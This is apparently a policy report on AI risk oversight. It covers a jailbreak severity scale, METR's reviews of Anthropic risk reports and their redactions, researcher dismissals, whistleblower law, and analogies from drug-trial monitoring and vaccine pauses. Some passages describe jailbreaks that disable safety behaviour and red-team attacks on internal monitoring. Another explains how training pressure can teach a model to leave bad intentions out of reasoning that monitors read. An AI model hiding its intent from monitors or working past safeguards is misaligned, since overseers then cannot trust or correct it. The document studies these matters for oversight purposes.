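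The 11 partners named at the launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Starting with these organisations is sensible because when Microsoft or a Linux Foundation project fixes a flaw, it fixes it for millions of users who never had access to the model.

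Governments and banks learned of the danger by other routes. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials, and UK AISI tested the model. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called the heads of large US banks to a meeting about the risks. Such a warning lets a bank add staff or speed up its repairs, but it is less useful than access because the bank still can't use the model to search its own code. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, so its competitors had a reasonable complaint even if Anthropic had chosen it purely for its security expertise.

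All 11 were also based in the United States. Hospitals and power companies elsewhere run much of the same commercial software and benefit from its repairs, but they also run their own code, which no American partner will check. The June order widened the gap, because at first only US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the successor model. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. A developer that wants to share a dangerous model with defenders abroad may need its own government's consent, much as the flu researchers did with their data.

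Giving more organisations early access raises the risk of a leak or misuse. If each of 50 organisations had a 1% chance of leaking the model or letting someone misuse it, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%, the same as for the ten research groups. The 1% figure is invented and the organisations differ greatly, but the arithmetic shows why a developer might refuse a trustworthy applicant. A 51st organisation would add about as much risk as the first, and its access would probably protect fewer people.

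How useful the head start was depends on how long it lasted and how many flaws defenders could fix in that time. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the model's lead, partners probably had a few months before similar abilities became widespread. Over 99% of the flaws were unrepaired at launch, so the shortage of people to check and fix them may have limited the benefit more than the number of partners did. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups as part of the programme, far less than the $100 million it offered in credits for finding more flaws.

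### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Someone who receives a report of a jailbreak has to decide how fast to act and whom to wake up. In June 2026 officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since published a draft of the scale it began preparing with other companies that month, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The new scale has four criteria:

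- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort or skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

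Suppose somebody posts a prompt on a public forum that makes a model write working attacks on hospital record systems. The prompt works on the first attempt, against many systems and many kinds of flaw, so it gets the highest scores for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Testers then find that a free hacking toolkit already contains all the same attacks. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 despite its other scores. If no other tool could produce the attacks, and they were as good as an expert's, the capability gain would be 4, the maximum. The total score would then also be the maximum, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-4.

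Anthropic's own examples follow the same pattern. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the company gave a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a simple database attack found in common tutorials. In another example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, would have been severe before the flaw became public in December 2021. Today it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

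The last criterion is discoverability. A technique that took months of specialist work and is known only to a trusted researcher scores 0, and one that is already public gets full marks. Publishing a technique therefore raises the jailbreak's severity score. A researcher could score a finding as it stands and again as if it were public, and use the difference to decide how long to wait before publishing.

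Capability gain will be the most disputed criterion, because a zero on it decides the overall rating. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, so the report that led to the shutdown would probably have been rated CJS-0 on this scale. Anthropic therefore helped write a test that supports its side of the June dispute. The test is still fair, for the reasons given earlier about marginal risk, and officials can repeat the comparison themselves. But the baseline rises with every new model, so a jailbreak could score zero even as attackers became much more dangerous.

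Resilient Cyber also points out that a CVSS severity score leaves out whether anyone is using a flaw and what the affected system controls. The US government recently stopped basing its repair deadlines on the score. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also objects to companies owning the scale that rates their products, and would prefer an established standards group such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The objection is sound, though its author is not neutral either, since he is a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project.

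On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Wider industry support makes it more likely that two developers will describe the same jailbreak in the same way, but the companies that sell the models are still writing the scale. Anthropic's draft also sets no level at which a government should restrict a model, which leaves the hardest decision to others. Anthropic has promised only that it will start deploying protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirms their severity.

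## Who can check or reveal evidence that a developer keeps private?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a finding will eventually become public. But developers never publish much of what they learn about their own models, sometimes because it would help an attacker or a competitor and sometimes because nobody requires them to. Outsiders can learn about this unpublished evidence only from people who have seen it, mostly external reviewers and the developers' own staff.

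### How a review of unpublished evidence works

METR, which examined four companies' internal models in early 2026, had tried out its methods on Anthropic the year before. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk" from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own initiative would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out how the reviewers checked this:

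1. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team two drafts, one complete and one with its planned redactions and replacement text. It also shared an internal team's critique and some raw test data.
2. METR sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken it on the relevant tests.
3. METR asked for more detail on five points. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were wrong, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.
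4. METR assessed the redactions. It considered how extensive they were, whether Anthropic's public reasons for them were good, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.
5. Anthropic read the review before publication, as the nondisclosure agreement allowed, and changed nothing.

Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a problem because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, so monitors that read the reasoning will miss them. Someone who had read only the finished report would have had no reason to ask about this pressure, but METR asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

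The redactions were small, and METR thought they were justified. It pushed back on one passage, which explained how Anthropic had ruled out a big jump in ability between models. Anthropic then added a public description of what it had shared with METR, and METR told readers that the redactions in this passage were the only ones material to its assessment. Readers therefore knew where the gap was and that someone outside the company had looked into it. But METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, so it had to rely on the company for those.

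### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had inadequate evidence for its claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model was too capable for most of the company's formal tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, conducted before the 18-person survey about Mythos Preview.

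The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could therefore have chosen "unlikely" while privately putting the chance at 40%, which is far too high to call the risk very low.

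Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, anyone who had wrongly given a reassuring one had no chance to correct it. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no".

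METR also objected that staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a threshold, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests having an outside group run these surveys and interviews. That would address the framing and the selective follow-up, but not people's poor judgement of their own productivity.

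METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had credibly reported it doing so after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Public use provides good evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

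METR published two versions of the May review. The first, which it recommended, covered the report as METR had received it, and the second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. This let the public see both the counting error and the correction. The 2025 review had been less open. An earlier draft listed six significant problems and the published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some in the meantime. Readers learned how many problems had been removed but not what they were.

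### The August 2026 report

METR had raised another objection in May, which soon became more important than the survey. Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate its research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically and dangerously while people still chose the direction of the work.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, addressed the speed of research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the 186-page report raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. It also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude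 was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products, and that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

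The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it made the answer sound more settled than Anthropic believed it was. Only someone who had both versions could have noticed. This is harder to catch than a redaction, because readers can see when a paragraph has been blacked out, but not when a summary has left out the company's uncertainty.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. The public learned this on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after Anthropic's report.

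### The November assessment and its missing evidence

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, based on a new investigation with much greater access. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

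METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It based this partly on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

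Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report states this at the top and quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

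It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly support more than one interpretation. This makes the gap more serious, because readers have to trust METR's judgement about how to combine ambiguous evidence, and experts with the same data often dispute such judgements. If the hidden evidence had been a single clear measurement, readers would only have needed to trust METR to report it accurately.

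On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Anthropic's agreement adds a little support for the conclusions, since it has the full data. But it was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before.

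### How independent are the reviewers?

METR doesn't need Anthropic's money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it depends on companies for continued access, and it has been candid about how this affects its work.

In the May review, Anthropic could veto publication, but it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review was published. Under the terms of the four-company Frontier Risk Report, the companies could not block the public report, but each could leave without anyone being told, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. So readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left.

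METR also admitted that it set a fairly high bar for challenging the companies' redactions, and mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Any careful author drops weak claims, but METR had a reason to apply this rule more strictly to claims that would annoy the companies, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer or regulator might have wanted more than anything else in the report.

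The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team had six members, with company computers and desks, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. The November assessment shows the limits of that promise, because Anthropic kept a right to remove most of the reasons for the conclusions it could not veto.

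Reviewers can also test a company's safeguards themselves. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and in October METR published an account of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. The company has much less control over what reviewers find in such exercises, though it still chooses which systems they can test.

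### What a reader can conclude from a redacted review

A reader of the November assessment can be fairly sure that competent outsiders spent weeks with Anthropic's data and came to believe that progress had accelerated. The reader also knows roughly where evidence is missing. This makes the assessment much better than an unsupported statement from the company.

The reader can't redo the analysis or tell whether the reviewers saw everything that mattered. Anthropic's mistaken first answer about training pressure was discovered only because METR happened to ask for more detail. A company could also leave out a relevant file, either by mistake or on purpose. METR's statement about redactions covers only what Anthropic showed METR and then removed from the public version.

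In all four reviews of Anthropic's reports described here, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low or very low. METR might have agreed because the risk really was low, or because its reviewers were reluctant to contradict Anthropic. Their specific criticisms may be more informative than this overall verdict. Reviewers eager to please would not have written, as METR's did in May, that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The May review is therefore a good reason to take METR's agreement seriously elsewhere.

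### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers depend on employees who will talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR. The company announced the departures on 1 October and accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

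Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, responded with a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

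On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have been allowed to talk to METR as part of his job but not to tell it everything, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules, since it could hardly invite reviewers in if each employee decided alone what to show them. But a company could also use a vague rule to remove people whose contacts it found inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because neither side has published enough to show what the researchers shared and what their instructions were.

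The effect on other staff does not depend on who was right. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say will tell a reviewer less, particularly about an awkward finding that is still uncertain. OpenAI could reduce this effect, without revealing anything about the three, by publishing its rules on what staff may tell METR and other reviewers.

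OpenAI had faced similar disputes in 2024. It fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov that year for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In August, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly advanced AI.

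In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and few laws then governed the risks that worried the signatories. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to accept public disclosure if those routes failed.

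### What the law protects

Two laws now protect some of these reports, and members of Congress have proposed a third. The three differ in whom an employee may tell and what the report must be about.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general, including contractors and former staff | Employees and contractors |
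| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The employer's reporting channel or a competent authority; the public only in limited cases | Federal officials, Congress, or someone suitable inside the company |
| What about | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal AI technology |
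| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable grounds to believe it was true when they reported it | Reasonable belief |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force; the AI Act set August 2026 as the date for covering its own breaches | Senators introduced it in May 2025 and it went to committee |

None of the three requires proof, so they can protect an employee who reports a provisional finding that later turns out to be wrong. But SB 53 requires the danger to be specific and substantial, unless the report concerns a breach of the law. An engineer who sees an unexplained entry in a server log may have reasonable cause to worry but not yet be able to name such a danger.

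SB 53 gives that engineer another option, because it also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose an Anthropic employee on the risk team had read both versions of the August report and reasonably believed that the public sentence about research speed was misleading in this way. SB 53 would probably have protected the employee for reporting it to the attorney general, even if the attorney general then found no breach. That finding would be quite likely, since the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and Anthropic's best estimate was below two.

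METR isn't on any of these lists of recipients. It is a private organisation with no official powers, so telling it something in confidence is not like telling a regulator. Korbak should not have needed a whistleblower law if he was acting within his job, but SB 53 would offer him little help if he went beyond his instructions because he thought METR ought to know about a danger. The law would also offer little help to someone who told a journalist. The 2024 letter had asked for an independent organisation to be included as a recipient, but California's legislators left that out.

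The EU directive offers a partial solution by letting an employer appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed its external reviewer, staff in the EU could report a suspected breach of the AI Act to people with the technical knowledge to assess it. The directive also protects staff who go public, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

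### Confidentiality and its costs

Competition is one of three main reasons for developers to keep safety evidence private. Details of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research would be very valuable to its rivals, and if they copied the methods, AI research would speed up across the field. Publishing evidence of acceleration could therefore add to the risk that METR was trying to measure. This argument is good but also convenient for developers, because it covers nearly any detail about a company's progress, and only people who have seen the detail can judge whether the argument applies.

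Another reason is security, which also limits how many reviewers a company should admit. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key it used for paid access to public models in March 2026, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with (METR, 2026, in a separate post). A parliamentary committee would be unlikely to match this level of secrecy.

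The last argument for privacy is that it encourages candour. METR conceded in June 2025 that disclosure rules might discourage developers from looking for risks, according to a summary by PulseAugur. The confidential version of Anthropic's August report gave a fuller picture of the company's doubts than the public one, which supports the idea that people write more frankly in private. But the public version left out that the true figure might be above two, which was what readers most needed to know and would have helped no competitor.

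Outsiders could check a good deal of private evidence without learning how to train a model. The wording of Anthropic's staff survey contained nothing about training, and anyone who saw the answer options could have noticed that the lowest one ran from 0 to 50%. METR found the flaw because Anthropic sent it the questions privately. If the questions had been public, a dozen people might have told the company about the problem within a day.

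Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for publication. She thinks outside groups can usefully check companies' claims, but that it is premature to call this "auditing" because there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors can work in private because they apply public accounting rules, but reviewers of AI risk are still inventing their rules, and other researchers can't improve a method without seeing the evidence it produced. On this view, a confidential review may be good enough to inform one company's decision but do little to establish a standard for the next one.

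In a June 2025 post, METR suggested disclosing information in tiers, with some going to government bodies, external researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. METR's home page also features a proposal for better informing people outside the companies about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. With tiered disclosure, a second group of experts, bound by the same secrecy, could have examined the redacted evidence behind the November assessment and reported whether they reached the same estimate. In the letter to the Commons committee, White praised Anthropic's work with UK AISI, which already handles secrets about unreleased models, but did not offer to show the institute what METR had seen.

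## How do medicine, chemicals and consumer products handle early warnings?

In many large clinical trials, independent experts see how treated patients compare with the others before the trial ends, but the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, does not. AI developers, by contrast, see their own results first and then decide what reviewers may look at.

### Boards that see the results first

Trials have used these groups, called data monitoring committees or boards, since at least the early 1960s. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that government advisers formally proposed them in 1967 because people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively. The FDA generally recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness,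 but its rules require one only for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent.

A board typically works like this:

1. Before anyone sees the results, the sponsor and the board agree on a charter. It covers when the board will meet, who may see the data, and how the board will decide whether to recommend stopping early.
2. A statistician, ideally with no other role in the trial, prepares two reports. The "open" report covers matters such as recruitment and dropouts, and the sponsor can read it. The "closed" report compares patients' outcomes under each treatment.
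3. Only the board and the statistician discuss the closed report.
4. The board advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

A board may have as few as three members, mostly doctors in the relevant field, with at least one statistician. The FDA advises sponsors to leave out people with a serious financial interest, doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial, and anyone with strong views about the treatments. But the sponsor usually appoints the members, much as an AI developer chooses its reviewers.

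To protect the final result, a drug's sponsor is not shown the interim comparison between the trial's treatment groups. A sponsor that knew its drug was failing on one measure might switch to another, and even an honest change would look suspicious. The FDA's own staff also generally avoid seeing the comparison for this reason.

AI developers need some of their test results to fix the model and protect their own systems, but they could be blind to others. An outside group could keep a private set of tests, run them on agreed dates and report only whether the model passed, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. The tests would need replacing far more often than a trial's measures do, because a hacking test can become too easy within months, while survival means the same thing throughout a five-year trial.

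### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A board that checks a trial's data several times is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers use the usual test, which gives a false positive 5% of the time. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. That is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

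*Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method*, which documents statistical software, names two popular remedies. Pocock's method (1977) uses the same stricter limit at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's (1979) is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. Both use the statistic z, which is the observed difference between the groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the O'Brien–Fleming limit at look k is

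z = 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Share of data collected | Limit for z | Chance of a result this extreme at this look if the drug does nothing | Observed effect needed, compared with the last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 5 times |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% | 1.67 times |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.26% | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.13% | The same |

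At the first look, the drug has to seem five times as effective as at the end, which is sensible because estimates from a few patients vary so much. The last limit is close to the 1.96 that a trial with a single look would use, so the early looks add only about 3% to the number of patients needed.

The limits are advisory, so the board can continue a trial that has crossed one, for instance because a safety problem has made the benefit less clear. Lan and DeMets (1983) made the method more flexible by spreading the 5% over the course of the trial, which allows unplanned or unevenly spaced looks.

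AI developers also check test results repeatedly, which can lead them to see a danger that isn't there or miss one that is. Suppose an inadequate safeguard has a 10% chance of passing a test. If a developer makes trivial changes and reruns the test up to five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, if the runs are independent. Fixing the number of attempts in advance would prevent this, or at least make it visible.

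The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds don't suit AI models. They are designed for trials that keep collecting data about one unchanging treatment, whereas each new version of a model is more like a new drug. They are also designed for claims of benefit, so a developer that applied them to signs of danger would require the strongest evidence at the start, when acting could prevent the most harm.

### Less proof for harm than for benefit

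The FDA says the boards that monitor clinical trials can usually accept "less rigorous proof of harm" than of benefit when deciding whether to stop a trial early. Suppose nine patients have died on a new drug and two in an equally large group on the standard treatment. If the treatments were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time, so the result misses even the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A board might still stop the trial. If the numbers were reversed, it would almost certainly wait for more data before concluding that the drug saves lives.

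The reason is that if the board wrongly stops a trial, patients may lose a useful drug, but if it wrongly continues, the people in the trial may die from a treatment they volunteered to test. Rudner likewise demanded more evidence about drugs than about belt buckles because a mistake about drugs can do more harm.

The looser standard has limits. A board that compares dozens of side effects will find some differences by chance, so the FDA tells boards to allow for chance findings. If the drug seems to be working, the board may need a more precise estimate of the harm, because patients might reasonably accept a small risk for a large benefit. The FDA's draft replacement for the guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), puts more weight on considering harms and benefits together. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring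 Committees*, the agency now stresses that a board should not judge safety data without data on how well the treatment works.

A board can also recommend a milder step than stopping the trial, such as lowering the dose, screening for people at high risk, or giving participants a new warning. Restricting an AI system's release and adding safeguards are similar intermediate steps.

Trials have the advantage of a control group. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than average, so a single heart attack in a trial of a diabetes drug is almost no evidence about the drug, and the board instead compares the number of heart attacks in each group. An AI developer that finds a few dozen reckless acts in its logs often has no such comparison. It can create one by giving an older model the same tasks, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows whether the new model is worse, but not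 how much harm a determined criminal would do with either model.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

Once a product is on sale, regulators have to work with less tidy evidence than a trial provides. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare and severe clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, or less than one known case per million doses.

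Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, explained that the pause was needed so that the CDC's vaccine advisers could review the cases and doctors could learn that heparin, a usual treatment for clots, might be dangerous for these patients. The pause could help people who had already received the vaccine as well as those still waiting for it.

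The pause lasted ten days. By the advisers' second emergency meeting on 23 April, there were 15 confirmed clotting cases, three of them fatal, in about 8 million doses. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes the analysis the committee used. Resuming vaccination for all adults would prevent an estimated 586 to 1,435 deaths from Covid-19 over six months and cause an expected 26 clotting cases. The benefits and risks were much closer for women under 50. In this group, a million doses would prevent about six deaths and 56 admissions to intensive care, and would cause about seven clotting cases. The committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination, with a new warning on the vaccine. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

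In *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) counted 54 cases and eight deaths among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021, or 3.8 cases per million doses. They concluded that the evidence supported a causal link. The agencies knew of only six cases when they paused use of the vaccine, but 39 of the 54 people had already received it by then.

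The early cases were a worse guide to who was at risk. In April, 87% of the patients were women under 50, and the reporting system had no confirmed cases in men. By August, women under 50 made up 48% of the patients, and 17 patients were men. If the committee had restricted the vaccine to men in April, it would have protected fewer people than it expected.

There is also no sign that the warning to doctors saved lives. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that survival got worse, but they don't show an improvement. Oliver and colleagues thought that the worst clots probably progressed too quickly for the warning to help. In December 2021 the committee voted 15–0 to prefer the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which by then were widely available and had a better balance of benefits and risks.

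The evidence on public confidence is mixed. In surveys cited by MacNeil and colleagues, willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April. In one poll, 40% of people said they had become more likely over the past month to get any Covid-19 vaccine. But in a survey by CVS Health, a pharmacy company, about half of unvaccinated people said they had become less likely to get one. These surveys can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the news about clots, and they covered only the first days after the pause began.

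The agencies could learn a lot in ten days because they had a national system for reporting side effects and knew how many doses people had received. Symptoms appeared within about two weeks, and the combination of clots and low platelets was unusual enough to recognise. AI has no good equivalent, since a company may not notice a break-in for months and may never learn which model the attackers used. A ten-day pause in access to a model is therefore useful mainly if somebody is testing it in the meantime.

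Governments could more easily copy how the agencies announced the pause. On the first day, the agencies published the number of cases and doses, their reasons, and when the advisers would meet. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, it did not even describe the flaw to Anthropic.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In March 1976, the same vaccine committee had faced a threat with far less data. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, had caught a new strain of "swine flu", and one had died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus of 1918–1919, which killed 40–50 million people.

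*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, lists four reasons officials had to expect an epidemic. New strains typically appeared late in one flu season and returned in force the next. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an 11-year cycle. Under another theory, deadly strains came back every 60 or 70 years. Finally, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

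These arguments were less independent than they seemed, because they all relied on a few past epidemics. Three dates are weak evidence for a cycle. The last argument also had a gap, because earlier scientists could easily have missed a new strain that infected a few people and died out.

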